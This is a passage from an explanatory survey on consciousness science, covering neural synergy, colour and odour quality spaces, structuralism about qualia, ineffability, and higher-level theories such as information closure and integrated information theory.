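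Synergy can also exist over time. Suppose two neurons are each on or off, and their states are random at every step, except that a matching pair will match again and a differing pair will differ again. Either neuron's state alone predicts nothing about the next step, but the two together provide one bit of information, because they show whether the neurons will match. Mediano and colleagues call a macro variable causally emergent if it predicts something about the system's future that no single part predicts. Whether the neurons match is such a variable. A stricter version requires the variable to outdo groups of parts as well. Under fairly general assumptions, a system can have causally emergent variables only if its dynamics are synergistic, so researchers can measure a brain's capacity for emergence without first proposing a particular macro variable.

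The two neurons together predict at least as well as the emergent variable, since they determine it completely. Causal emergence in this sense is therefore compatible with supervenience and does not imply strong emergence. It also differs from closure, because a neuron that never changed its state would be closed but not synergistic.

The amount of synergy depends on how the researcher divides the system into parts. We could describe the same two neurons by the first neuron's state and whether the second neuron's state matches it. This description contains the same information, but one of its parts predicts its own future, and the synergy disappears. Mediano and colleagues consider this appropriate for a theory of wholes and parts, because the relation between whole and parts should change when the parts change. In a brain, the measured synergy therefore depends on whether the researcher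 treats neurons, regions or electrodes as the parts. When the data come from observation alone, synergy generally measures prediction, not the effects of interventions.

Andrea Luppi, who co-wrote the review, and colleagues have applied information decomposition to anaesthesia and to disorders of consciousness, in which people with brain injuries may be awake but show little or no awareness. Anaesthesia is especially useful because researchers can compare the same brain with and without consciousness. If synergy fell as people became unresponsive and returned as they woke, that would suggest that some form of integration accompanies consciousness. But an anaesthetic also affects blood flow, arousal and the general rhythm of brain activity, any of which could change the measured synergy. Comparisons with patients are harder to interpret, because an injury changes much else in the brain and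 some patients who cannot respond may still be conscious.

A measure that tracked the presence of consciousness perfectly would still not locate a quale, because the total synergy in a person's brain could be the same whether they were seeing red or green. To find V, researchers need recordings in which the colour a person experiences changes while they stay awake. They could then test whether V and a few companion variables are closed with respect to the activity of individual neurons. To answer McLean, they would need a further comparison that included the chemistry around those neurons as well.

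## Matching the structure of experience to neural variables

Many variables in the brain change when the colour in view changes, so this alone is a poor reason to pick one of them as V. V should also reflect how similar colours look. Orange looks more like red than like blue, and people largely agree on thousands of such comparisons. If the experiences of red, orange and blue are three values of V, the values for red and orange should be close together and the value for blue further away.

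### Comparing two sets of distances

*Quality space computations for consciousness* (Fleming and Shea, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Participants judge how alike pairs of stimuli are, either by rating them or indirectly, for example by picking the odd one out of three. These judgements give one number for each pair. Researchers then use multidimensional scaling to look for a map with few dimensions, called a quality space, on which the distances between points match these numbers. They also record brain responses to the same stimuli, calculate how far apart the response patterns are, and correlate the two sets of distances. Because this comparison (representational similarity analysis) uses only distances, it works even though ratings and firing rates have different units.

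As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person rates the differences among four colours, and an experimenter records from two groups of neurons in each of two brain areas, A and B. In area A, the two groups fire at 10 and 10 spikes per second for red, 16 and 10 for yellow, 16 and 18 for green, and 10 and 18 for blue. Area B responds in the same way, except that its responses to yellow and green are swapped. In area A, the responses to red and green differ by 6 in one group and 8 in the other, so the distance between them is √(6² + 8²) = 10.

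| Pair | Rated difference | Distance in area A | Distance in area B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red–yellow | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| green–blue | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| yellow–green | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| red–blue | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| red–green | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| yellow–blue | 5 | 10 | 6 |

The ratings fit a flat map exactly, with the colours at the corners of a 3 by 4 rectangle. If all six ratings were equal, the map would need a third dimension. The distances in area A are always twice the rated differences, so the correlation is 1. In area B it is −1, because the colours that look most alike produce the least similar responses. Yet the experimenter could identify the colour in view equally well from either area, since both have the same four patterns.

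### Colour in the visual cortex

Something like this contrast exists in the human brain. In *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, Brouwer and Heeger (2009) scanned five people with normal colour vision while they looked at eight hues. The hues had the same lightness and were evenly spaced around a circle centred on grey in CIE L\*a\*b\*, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look like equal differences in colour. Each hue appeared for 1.5 seconds as a pattern of drifting rings, while the participants kept their gaze and attention steady by watching for a particular pair of letters at the centre of the screen. The scanner measured changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity, in thousands of small blocks of tissue called voxels.

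A program learned the response patterns from all but one of the scanning runs, then tried to identify the colours in the remaining run. With data from all five people combined, it was right 93% of the time using V1, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and 73% of the time using V4, a later visual area. Guessing would give 12.5%. Each area's average response hardly differed between colours, so the program must have relied on the pattern across voxels.

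Brouwer and Heeger then reduced each pattern to the two numbers that captured most of the variation, and plotted the eight colours. In V4 the colours formed a rough circle, in order of hue. In V1, repeated responses to the same colour lay closer together, which is why the program did so well there, but neighbouring clusters did not always belong to similar colours. They also fitted a model of colour tuning with one colour left out. For V1, accuracy was 81% on colours included in the fitting and 45% on colours left out, while for V4 it was nearly the same on both. So in V4 the response to orange falls roughly between the responses to red and yellow, as the colour itself does. A simulation that only compared the signals from the eye's three types of cone cell reproduced several features of V1, including the poor results with left-out colours.

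Fleming and Shea cite these results as a sign that activity in V4, but not in V1, is part of the basis of colour experience. The evidence is suggestive but has gaps. The circle came from a colour standard, not from the participants' own judgements. The light at the eye changed whenever the experience did, so V4 might only be tracking the light. When Brouwer and Heeger searched the less prominent components of the V1 responses, they also found pairs that put the colours in good order. These accounted for less than 2% of the variation, compared with about 11% for the first two components, so it is reasonable to discount them. But then whether an area has the right structure depends partly on which aspects of its activity the researcher counts. This is a milder form of the problem with flexible maps in artificial networks.

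Decoding accuracy is an even less reliable guide, because it depends on the instrument. *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* used optical imaging in monkeys and found the opposite order, with eight hues easier to identify from V4 than from V1. A scanner can miss colour-selective neurons if those preferring different colours are evenly mixed within each voxel.

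### Matching colours without labels

The comparisons so far pair the response to red with the rating of red. Pairing colours by their labels between two people would assume that the same tomato gives them the same quale, which is the question. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues avoided this assumption in *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025). In an online experiment, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably red–green colour-blind, judged how different the two colours in a pair looked. The 93 colours made 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. Each person judged at most 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled the answers of randomly chosen groups of 128 people and built one quality space per group.

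A program then matched the colours of two groups using only the distances within each space. It looked for a matching in which colours that are close together in one space have partners that are close together in the other. Since 93 colours allow about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matchings, the program could not try them all. It ran 200 searches with different settings and starting points and kept the result with the smallest mismatch in distances. Only then did the researchers look at the labels. The table gives the averages over 20 random pairs of groups:

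| Groups compared | Same colour is the best match | Same colour is among the best three | Same colour is among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

An ordinary comparison with labels would have made the last difference look small. In one example, the distances correlated at 0.88 between two typical groups and still at 0.66 between a typical and a colour-blind group. The matching probably failed because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind groups' space but far apart in the typical groups' space.

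These results compare groups, and group averages can agree even when the members differ. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that reliably comparing two individuals would take more than 4,000 judgements from each. People may also answer partly from what they know about colours, not only from how the colours look. This worry is serious because a language model can do the task. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* applied the same method to GPT-4. The colour-blind participants' space matched neither GPT-4's (1%) nor that of people with typical vision (8%). Since colour-blind people learn the same language as everyone else, their judgements must reflect more than common knowledge about colour words. Researchers can also make the task less verbal. *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task* (2025)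 used a visual interface simple enough for young children.

### Smell

Odours are a harder case because they have no obvious physical ordering like the wavelengths of light, but they do seem to have a stable quality space. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* compared odour spaces built by different methods and found that many shared a structure with relatively few dimensions. One space predicted another with a correlation of 0.85.

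*Single‐Neuron Responses to Odor‐Related Words in the Human Amygdala* summarises recordings that Kehl and colleagues made from individual human neurons. Neurons in the piriform cortex, an early area for smell, mainly encoded which chemical was present, while activity in the amygdala and hippocampus reflected the subjective quality of the odour. V1 and V4 differ in a similar way, with activity in the earlier area corresponding more closely to the stimulus and activity in the later area corresponding more closely to how it seems.

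*Separable and integrated pleasantness coding for appetitive and aversive odors* also compares ratings with brain activity along one dimension of smell, pleasantness. The researchers sorted each participant's trials into seven levels of rated pleasantness and sampled equal numbers from each, so that no level would dominate the comparison. They repeated the analysis using absolute pleasantness, which treats a delightful smell and a revolting one as alike because both are far from neutral. This helps separate pleasantness from how strongly an odour stands out. They also used the auditory cortex and a region of white matter for comparison. Coffee and roses can be equally pleasant but smell different, so even a perfect match with pleasantness would not locate the quality of a smell.

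A further difficulty is that the piriform cortex has no orderly map of odours and its responses change over time, as *Wider Than the Sky* emphasises. If lemon smells the same next month but evokes a different pattern there, its quale cannot be a fixed firing pattern in that area. The quale could still be a position in a structure, as long as the distances between the patterns for different odours stay the same as the patterns change.

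### Does the structure fix the quale?

The matching method does not depend on structuralism about qualia, the view that an experience is of red because of its relations to other experiences. Fleming and Shea point out that researchers could use similarities between colour experiences to find their neural basis even if those similarities were only an incidental feature of the experiences.

They also separate two ideas about how a quality space might show up in experience. The modest idea is that people experience relations only between qualities that are present, such as the contrast between a tomato and its leaves. The stronger idea is that the whole space, including parts the person is not currently experiencing, affects every experience. Fleming and Shea compare this to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where the user is in relation to everything else on the screen. If the stronger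 idea is right, a creature that could only ever see one kind of flash would not see it as having any particular colour.

The classic objection to structuralism is the inverted spectrum, a thought experiment that John Locke described in the seventeenth century. Two people both call tomatoes red and grass green, but a tomato looks to one of them the way grass looks to the other. If the quality space has a symmetry, similarity judgements cannot reveal such a swap. For example, swapping red with yellow and blue with green leaves all the invented ratings above unchanged. The difference between red and blue becomes the difference between yellow and green, which is also 4. Of the 24 ways to assign the four colours to the corners of the rectangle, four fit the ratings perfectly. With eight evenly spaced hues on a circle, as in Brouwer and Heeger's experiment, 16 assignments fit, so without the labels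 nobody could tell which point was red.

Symmetry is also a problem within one person's experience. In the example, red and yellow have the same set of distances to the other colours: 3, 4 and 5. If a quale consisted only of relations, it is hard to see what would make red and yellow look different.

Structuralists can reply that the actual space of colours is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue. Darkening orange produces brown, which many people think of as a different colour, but darkening blue just gives dark blue. Someone whose yellow and blue were swapped would therefore make different judgements about lightness. A little irregularity would also remove the ambiguity in the example. If the person had rated red and yellow 2 apart and red and blue 5 apart, only one of the 24 assignments would fit.

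Kawakita and colleagues' results support this reply. If the space of their 93 colours had a strong symmetry, the program would have found at least two equally good matchings and often chosen the wrong one. Instead, all 20 comparisons between typical groups gave results well above chance.

But asymmetry rules out only rearrangements of the same set of qualia, not a person whose colour qualia all differ from everyone else's but stand in the same relations to one another. Allen stresses in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a change in one colour would alter its relations to all the others. If red looks different to two people with the same overall structure, every other colour must look different too. Structuralists would deny that such a person is possible, because they hold that qualia with all the same relations are the same qualia. Similarity judgements cannot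 settle the dispute, since both sides predict the same judgements.

Allen attributes to this line of research the hypothesis that people with the same overall structure have the same experiences. Kawakita and colleagues, however, treat matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for having the same experiences, and give language models as a reason for caution. If structure were sufficient, a model whose colour judgements matched a person's would share that person's qualia. A structuralist can avoid this conclusion by requiring the matching relations to hold between experiences, not just between outputs, but then needs an independent way to tell whether a system has experiences.

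If every relation counts, the necessary condition also has the odd consequence that a person who confuses red with green must experience blue differently, since their blue has different relations to red and green. This might be true, but the failed matching does not show it, because the failure could come entirely from the reds and greens. A more useful version of structuralism would measure how much a particular quale differs when part of the space changes.

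Fleming and Shea suggest that experiments could go beyond correlation by using brain stimulation or training to change the neural space. Suppose stimulation brought V4's responses to two shades of green closer together. If the shades then looked more alike, even though the light hadn't changed, the distances in V4 would be more than a by-product of the stimulus. If the shades looked no more alike than before, those distances would probably not be the ones that matter to how similar the shades look.

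### Why qualia seem simple

People who can place red precisely among the other colours still find it hard to say what red itself is like. It seems to have no parts to describe. This seems to be a problem for the identity claim, because a variable computed from millions of neurons has a complicated basis that someone could describe at length.

In *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023) attribute the difficulty to a loss of information. They represent the state of the brain as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. Connections between neurons move the point, and in some regions they draw it towards a stable pattern, called an attractor, as when a Hopfield network settles into a stored memory. Every state in the region around an attractor, called its basin, ends up at that attractor, so the attractor doesn't show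 where in the basin the state began. Attractors are common in recordings from the cortex, and some researchers use them to model working memory, which holds a few items in mind for a short time.

In this model, the richness of an experience is the amount of information in the conscious state, and its ineffability is the amount lost in later processing. As an invented example, suppose a state can take 1,024 equally likely forms, which is 10 bits of information. If the dynamics sort these evenly into eight attractors, only 3 bits remain. If the person has four words for the eight attractors, each covering two of them, a verbal report carries 2 bits. The other 8 bits are ineffable in Ji and colleagues' sense, although none of them is mysterious.

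Communication between people loses more information, because the listener has to reconstruct the speaker's state from words. Ji and colleagues prove a result linking greater differences between two people's cognitive processing to greater ineffability, and they distinguish these differences from a lack of knowledge. They also point out that the brain could estimate roughly how much information it is losing. This would physically explain why people say their experiences are beyond description. Such an explanation matters to illusionists as much as to those who think qualia are real.

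The model does not determine which state in this sequence is the quale. If the quale is the detailed state before the loss, people experience more than they can report, and a V identified only from reports would miss part of the experience. If the quale is the attractor, the lost detail was never felt, and V can be a fairly coarse variable. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether experience is richer than what working memory can hold. Ji and colleagues intend their account to be useful to both sides, so it cannot settle which version of the identity claim is correct.

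Dennett had a related explanation. He thought qualia seem to have no parts because people discriminate them at low resolution. If vision were as coarse as smell, he suggested, a passing bird would make the whole sky go "birdish", and nobody could say what birdishness consisted of. Practice can improve this resolution, as when music lovers and wine enthusiasts learn to pick out components in what once seemed indivisible. Dennett also cited David Huron's work, which traces the distinctive feel of each note in the musical scale to structured properties of its neural representation.

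Dennett explained the low resolution partly by saying that the brain presents its own activity to itself in simplified form, much as icons on a computer screen hide the details of the machine from the user. He added that different parts of the brain need something like a common language, since a pattern of spikes that means one thing in the smell system may mean nothing elsewhere.

As in the beer example, it is unclear whether training changes the taste itself or only gives wine enthusiasts access to components that were already there. Neural recordings made before and after training could help distinguish these. If the distance between the neural responses to two wines stayed the same in the areas for smell and grew only in areas involved in judgement and report, that would favour the explanation that training improves access. If it also grew in the areas for smell, the experience itself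 may have changed.

Both accounts give a good explanation of why people cannot put the details of an experience into words. They also show why the apparent simplicity of red is weak evidence against identifying it with a complicated neural variable, since people would find such a variable simple if they could not distinguish its parts. Whether they explain the felt quality itself is more doubtful. In *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, Kleiner (2019) cites Thomas Nagel's view that an objective description of the structure of perception would leave something out, and David Chalmers's view that people can communicate the relations between experiences even if they cannot communicate their intrinsic quality. On this view, the loss of information explains why the look of red is hard to describe, but not why red looks like anything. The birdish sky would still look some way to the person under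 it, and a camera that compresses its pictures loses information without, presumably, finding anything ineffable. Ji and colleagues themselves say that their model may not settle every question about the gap between physical processes and experience. (A later section considers the general argument that structure can never yield experience.)

Kleiner defines a quale as any aspect of experience that no reasonable method can identify across different people. If structuralism is true, matching people's quality spaces might eventually make this identification possible for the way red looks, which would then no longer count as a quale in Kleiner's sense. If structuralism is false, people's quality spaces could match in every measurable relation, and the match would still not show whether red looks the same to them.

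## Theories that place experience at a higher level

A structural match between neural activity and experience does not show which level of description the experience belongs to. Even if the distances between firing patterns in V4 matched people's judgements of colour similarity perfectly, the distances between states of larger groups of neurons might match them too, since a group's activity only summarises the activity of its members. Several theories of consciousness include a rule for choosing the level. They differ in which variables are supposed to be the experience, what makes the level of those variables the right one, and what evidence would count against the theory.

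### Qualia inside a virtual machine

A chess program on a laptop keeps a record of the board, a list of possible moves, and a score for each move. A technician who opened the laptop would not find a physical part that is the list of moves. Computer scientists call such a system a virtual machine, because its parts exist only at the level of the program. These parts still affect one another. If the score for one move drops, the program chooses another.

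In *Virtual machines and consciousness* (2003), Aaron Sloman and Ron Chrisley start from the idea that the word "consciousness" has no well-defined meaning but refers to aspects of how humans and animals process information. They recommend identifying these aspects by designing virtual machines that have them. They describe the mind as many processes that run at once, at different speeds, and influence each other, whereas textbook versions of functionalism often treat it as being in one overall state at a time. If so, a quale could be a state of one component of the mind rather than of the whole person.

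*Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia* (Chrisley and Sloman, 2016) applies this to perception. Seeing produces many data structures between the eye and the final judgement about what is there. Some systems can attend to a few of these structures and learn to tell changes in the world from changes in themselves, such as those caused by tapping the lower eyelid. Art school can extend this ability. Other structures stay hidden, sometimes because new data overwrite them before any other process can record them. Similarly, everyone who understands speech analyses its sounds, word parts and grammar, but only expert linguists notice all of these levels.

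Chrisley and Sloman propose that qualia are properties of whichever virtual-machine states, or components of those states, cause people to talk and think about qualia. To the person, these properties may seem intrinsic, private, indescribable and directly known. Chrisley and Sloman think the person is wrong about this, but they do not conclude that there are no qualia. They argue that people with a false theory of qualia can still be talking about something real, just as ancient people with a false theory of gold were talking about the same metal as modern chemists.

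This separates them from philosophers such as Dennett, who deny that qualia exist. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett also described the conscious mind as a kind of virtual machine running on the brain's parallel hardware, so the two sides could agree about the architecture. Chrisley and Sloman explain the difference with the standard distinction between illusion and hallucination. Seeing a straight stick as bent is an illusion, because there is a stick, while seeing a stick where there is none is a hallucination. They hold that qualia exist but that introspection misrepresents them, as in an illusion. This position has the advantage of allowing for something it is like to be the person with the illusion. It is harder to say that all experience is a hallucination, since having a hallucination seems to require experience.

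The virtual-machine view selects a level by its effects on what people say and think. This rule is not very precise, because many states lie on the causal path from the eye to the word "red", including the detailed neural state and the attractor it settles into, and the rule does not determine which of them is the quale. The rule also excludes qualia that have no effect on behaviour, which Chalmers's view of emergence allows. Such qualia would not cause anyone to use the word "qualia", so the word could not refer to them. The virtual-machine view would have a problem if talk about qualia had no common source, because the word would then have nothing in particular to refer to. This would be the case if, for example, one mechanism explained what people say about pain, an unrelated one explained what they say about colour, and reading philosophy explained the rest.

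### McDermott's self-model

McDermott, in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his book *Mind and Mechanism* (2001), describes a mechanism that could produce talk about qualia. He imagines a robot with three colour filters like the three types of cone in the human eye. One module compares the filters' output with stored colours and passes only the resulting judgements of similarity to the parts that control speech. The robot can pick out a green house, but if asked how it recognises the colour, it can reply only that the house looks like other green things. The speech system receives no information about the filters, so the robot cannot mention them, and as far as it can tell, green things share a property that has no parts.

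Giving the robot more access would only move the problem. If it could examine a colour as a string of binary digits, it could explain how one colour differs from another but not how it tells a 1 from a 0. McDermott suggests that the digits would seem to have indescribable qualities of "one-ish"-ness and "zero-ness".

McDermott gives a similar account of unpleasantness. In his example, a robot searches a burning building for a baby. It can explain that it takes one corridor rather than another because there is less fire there, but it has no further reason for wanting to avoid destruction. It has that preference because its designers put it there, which is a cause and not a reason the robot could offer. While the robot stays in the building, the report from its heat sensor keeps drawing the robot's attention and carries a label meaning "to be avoided". McDermott calls this "something like a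 quale of unpleasantness". He thinks it accounts for only one dimension of an experience, much as pleasantness is only one dimension of a smell.

Both cases depend on a self-model, a representation that a system uses to predict or describe itself. McDermott argues that the human self-model represents a single person who makes free choices and has sensations. In his view, a sensation is a perceptual event as this model represents it. An event that the model never represents is not felt, just as a thermostat can react to heat without feeling hot. Some philosophers who emphasise inner monitoring, such as William Lycan, think it makes people aware of qualia that were already there, whereas McDermott thinks there are no qualia until the self-model represents them.

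The level of experience is therefore the level at which the brain describes itself, even if the description is simplified. McDermott admits that there is no evidence for this yet. The evidence would be a cognitive science that found such self-models in brains and used them to explain every report of a sensation. Anyone who still believed in a separate consciousness would then have to accept that it was not needed to explain why people believe they have it. The theory would be wrong if people had experiences that their self-models did not represent. That would be difficult to show, because people could not report such an experience at the time, and McDermott thinks that memories of events also record how the self-model represented them.

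McDermott's theory also has a consequence for the inverted spectrum. Each quale exists only within one self-model, so he thinks it makes no sense to compare two people's qualia directly. Researchers can compare the similarity relations in two people's quality spaces, and there is nothing else to compare.

### Closure as the mark of consciousness

Acer Chang, Martin Biehl and colleagues (2020) base their Information Closure Theory of Consciousness on a mathematical property of a process rather than on what a person reports. They observe that people are not aware of the states of individual neurons, which are noisy, or of patterns that extend across several people, such as a conversation's effect on a crowd. Experience seems to vary with something in between, such as the activity of populations of neurons. They hypothesize that a process is conscious when it is closed at some coarse scale and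 carries information about its environment.

Let Y be the process and E its environment. The theory measures non-trivial closure by

level = I(next Y ; present E) − I(next Y ; present E, given present Y)

The first term is the information that the environment carries about the next state of the process. The second is the part of this information that the present state of the process does not already provide. The level is therefore high when the environment carries a lot of information about the next state and the present state already provides most of it. The theory takes this quantity as the level of consciousness and the current state of Y as its content. If Y tracked colour, for example, one state of Y would correspond to seeing red and another to seeing green.

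A lamp that is red half the time and green half the time shows how the measure works. In the first three rows of the table below, a circuit copies the lamp's colour one step later. In the last row, a sealed watch alternates between two states and has no connection to the lamp.

| Process | First term (bits) | Second term (bits) | Level (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a lamp that changes at random every step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
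| Copy of a lamp that changes 10% of the time | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| Copy of a lamp that alternates strictly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sealed watch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The watch is closed only trivially, because it carries no information about the lamp. The theory excludes noise, constants and isolated mechanisms for the same reason, even though they are closed too.

The theory explains why reflexes can occur without awareness. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, what the neurons in the reflex do next depends almost entirely on the tap, not on their own earlier state. A process that models the world can continue for a while on its own, as when someone closes their eyes and imagines walking through a familiar room. The theory also predicts that non-trivial closure at the relevant scale decreases under anaesthesia and in dreamless sleep. It further predicts that the content of experience changes when the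 coarse state changes, but not when individual neurons change and the coarse state stays the same.

These predictions could fail, which is a strength of the theory, but its measure has problems. The first three rows of the table describe the same circuit, and its level rises from 0 to 1 bit only because the lamp becomes more predictable. If level means how conscious a process is, the theory implies that the same mechanism can become more conscious because the statistics of its surroundings change. Unexpected flashes are also a problem. The process could not have predicted the flash, so the information about it adds equally to both terms and contributes nothing to the level, yet people often experience such flashes vividly. A defender could reply that the flash becomes conscious slightly later, once a closed process has absorbed it, but the theory would then need to specify how long this takes.

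Simple devices are also a problem for the theory. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, can keep matching the planets' positions for years after someone sets it. Its next state carries information about the sky, and it reaches that state without input from the sky. The theory therefore seems to assign the orrery a positive level of consciousness. One could accept this result or add requirements to the theory.

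The definition also does not select a single level, because several of a system's closed levels may carry information about the environment. Unless another rule excludes some of them, one brain could contain several conscious processes with different contents.

### Integrated information and the choice of grain

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, has a rule that selects one level. The theory starts from five properties of experience that Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, consider self-evident. An experience exists for the person who has it, has structure, is specific, is unified, and has definite borders. Unity means, for example, that someone who sees the word "HONEYMOON" has one experience of the word, not one of "HONEY" and another of "MOON". They take definite borders to mean that a person does not have a second experience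 at the same time that lacks colour, or one that flows a thousand times faster.

The theory then requires the physical basis of an experience to have matching properties. It describes them in terms of cause-effect power, the way a system's present state makes some of its own previous and next states more likely than they would otherwise be. *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024) sets out the procedure for finding the right system:

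1. Choose a set of units and treat everything outside it as a fixed background.
2. Find the previous state and the next state that the set's present state specifies most strongly.
3. Divide the set into parts and calculate how much of this cause-effect power the division destroys. Repeat for every possible division, and keep the result for the one that makes the least difference. This is the set's integrated information, φₛ.
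4. Repeat for every other set. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest φₛ counts.

Two units that are each on or off illustrate the third step. Suppose that each unit copies the other and both are on, so both will stay on. Dividing the pair by replacing the signal from the first unit to the second with random noise would make the second unit's next state random. Because the division changes how the pair behaves, the two units form a single system. If each unit copied only itself, the division would change nothing, and they would be two separate systems even if an observer grouped them together.

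The fourth step has to compare levels of description as well as sets of units. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) allows the units to be brain regions, groups of neurons, single neurons, molecules or anything smaller, and the time step to be anything from minutes to microseconds or less. The correct grain is the one that gives the whole system the highest φₛ. Each unit must also be irreducible to its constituents. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) gives minicolumns, groups of roughly 100 to 1,000 neurons, as a possible result for the brain. If these were the right units, neither single neurons nor larger regions could be units over the same tissue. The theory excludes them because otherwise the same cause-effect power would be counted more than once.

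An example with two imperfect AND gates shows how this differs from looking for closed levels. Marshall and colleagues have studied when large units can have more cause-effect power than the small units that make them up, and *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) returns to the question with a system of this kind. An AND gate should be on at the next step only if both its inputs are on now. The two gates here, A and B, each take both A and B as inputs, and each gives the wrong output with probability p. Together they can be treated as one large unit that is on only when both gates are on.

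With p = 0.1, if both gates are on, the large unit stays on with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In each of the three microstates where the large unit is off, each gate is on at the next step with probability 0.1, so the large unit comes on with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The large unit is therefore exactly closed. The pair of gates is trivially closed too, so closure does not favour either description.

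IIT compares the φₛ of the large unit with that of the pair of gates. In the original analysis, the large unit had more cause-effect power. The 2025 paper uses a revised measure, which requires a state to leave a range of alternatives open as well as make one of them more likely. Being very reliable can therefore be a disadvantage. For example, when the large unit is off, it stays off 99% of the time, which leaves little else open. On this measure, whether the large unit or the pair of gates has the higher φₛ depends on p.

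This result shows that the theory can give a definite answer where closure gives none, but the answer is fragile. If a slight change in p reversed the result, the physical basis of the experience would switch from two units to one, although the gates would behave almost exactly as before. The answer also depends on the details of a formula that the theory's supporters have revised several times.

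Nobody can carry out the full search for a brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but they form about 8 × 10⁹⁰ sets, even if larger and smaller units are ignored, and each set can be divided in many ways. IIT's evidence therefore comes from comparing the general organisation of different parts of the brain. Tononi and Koch point out that the cerebellum contains 69 of the brain's 86 billion neurons, yet people who lose nearly all of it do not report a loss of consciousness. IIT's explanation is that the cerebellum lacks integration, because its many small circuits work largely independently. Evidence that the cerebellum had more integrated information than the cortex would count heavily against the theory.

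### A causal structure, not a program

Once the search has selected a system, IIT describes how each combination of its units constrains the system's past and future, and how these constraints overlap. IIT calls this description the Φ-structure and identifies it with the whole experience. The look of red would be part of such a structure.

An ordinary macro variable, such as the temperature of a gas, depends only on the system's current microstate. A Φ-structure also depends on what the system would do in other states, so two systems in the same microstate can have different Φ-structures. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) emphasises that, according to IIT, even inactive elements contribute. A silent neuron that could have fired constrains the system differently from one that could not.

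For the same reason, a Φ-structure is not a program. *From cacophony to hierarchy* says that IIT describes "what the physical system can do to itself", and that simulating integration on a serial computer would not reproduce the cause-effect structure of the original. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) predicts that an ordinary computer would break up into many small parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. On this view, a silicon brain could still be conscious if its components influenced one another in much the same way as neurons do.

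The requirement that units be irreducible makes it difficult for the search over grains to find a simulated brain's neurons among the large units of the computer. In the example of c = a + b, the number 7 is stored as eight binary digits at one memory location. The programmer treats them as one variable, but the digits do not act on each other while they sit in memory, so dividing them removes no interaction. Over a longer time step the processor does connect them, and whether they then form an irreducible unit requires a calculation.

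Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) did such a calculation in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* for a small network of on-off units and a simple computer, built from units of the same type, that could be programmed to simulate it. The computer reproduced the network's behaviour exactly but had a different cause-effect structure. They also showed that this holds whatever function the simulated network performs. According to IIT, a computer could therefore behave just like a person, perhaps even by simulating the person's neurons, without having the same experience.

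The result shows that copying a program doesn't copy a Φ-structure, but it applies to experience only if IIT is right that experience is a Φ-structure. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes IIT's position as a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, because it denies human-level consciousness to a conventional computer however its software is organised. A functionalist could take this as a reason to reject IIT. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues instead that a brain and a machine with the same intrinsic organisation at a given grain have the same properties relevant to consciousness. Like IIT, it holds that the system's own dynamics, not an outside interpreter, should constrain the grain, but it leaves open how to choose it.

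### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) argued that no experiment on behaviour could support IIT's claims about causal structure. Their unfolding argument concerns networks with loops, in which activity can return to the units it came from. A network without loops can produce the same outputs for any limited period by using a new layer of units for each time step.

For example, a single unit can track whether it has received an odd or even number of pulses. It combines each new input with its own previous state, which requires a loop. A network without loops can do the same for three inputs. One layer records the first input, the next combines it with the second, and a third adds the last. Both networks always give the same answer, but IIT assigns no consciousness to a network without loops.

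If a person's brain were replaced with an unfolded version that produced the same behaviour, the replacement would say that it saw red whenever the original would have, even though IIT implies that it would experience nothing. Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories based on causal structure are either false, if we trust such reports, or can't be tested scientifically, if we don't.

*Falsification and consciousness* (2020) generalises the problem. To test a theory, researchers compare the experience it predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience they infer from reports or behaviour. If the internal workings can vary while the reports stay the same, the theory's predictions will sometimes conflict with the reports. But if predictions and reports can never differ, no experiment can refute the theory. The problem therefore affects many theories besides IIT, including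 those that equate consciousness with behaviour.

Supporters of IIT reply that reports are a starting point and not a definition of consciousness. Each person knows from their own case that they are conscious, and researchers can reasonably trust healthy adults' reports. Researchers can test a theory in these adults and then extend it to cases where reports are missing or unreliable. Nobody uses an unfolded brain in this process, and such a brain would have to be impractically large to match a normal brain's behavior for more than a brief period.

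The reply answers the charge that IIT cannot be tested at all, since findings about the cortex and cerebellum could still count against it. But two theories could agree about every human being and disagree about an unfolded network, and no report from the network would show which was right. The same problem can arise within one brain. IIT implies that disabling silent neurons would immediately change a person's experience, but the person's reports would stay the same as long as the remaining neurons fired as before.

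### Abstraction layers and latent variables

In *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) suggests that if qualia such as the colour red can be broken down into something more basic, they are like an abstraction layer in a computer. An abstraction layer hides the details of the layer below it, as the screen icons do in Dennett's comparison. Bennett treats hardware as another layer, which physics interprets as hardware interprets software. He argues that we cannot know where the stack of layers ends.

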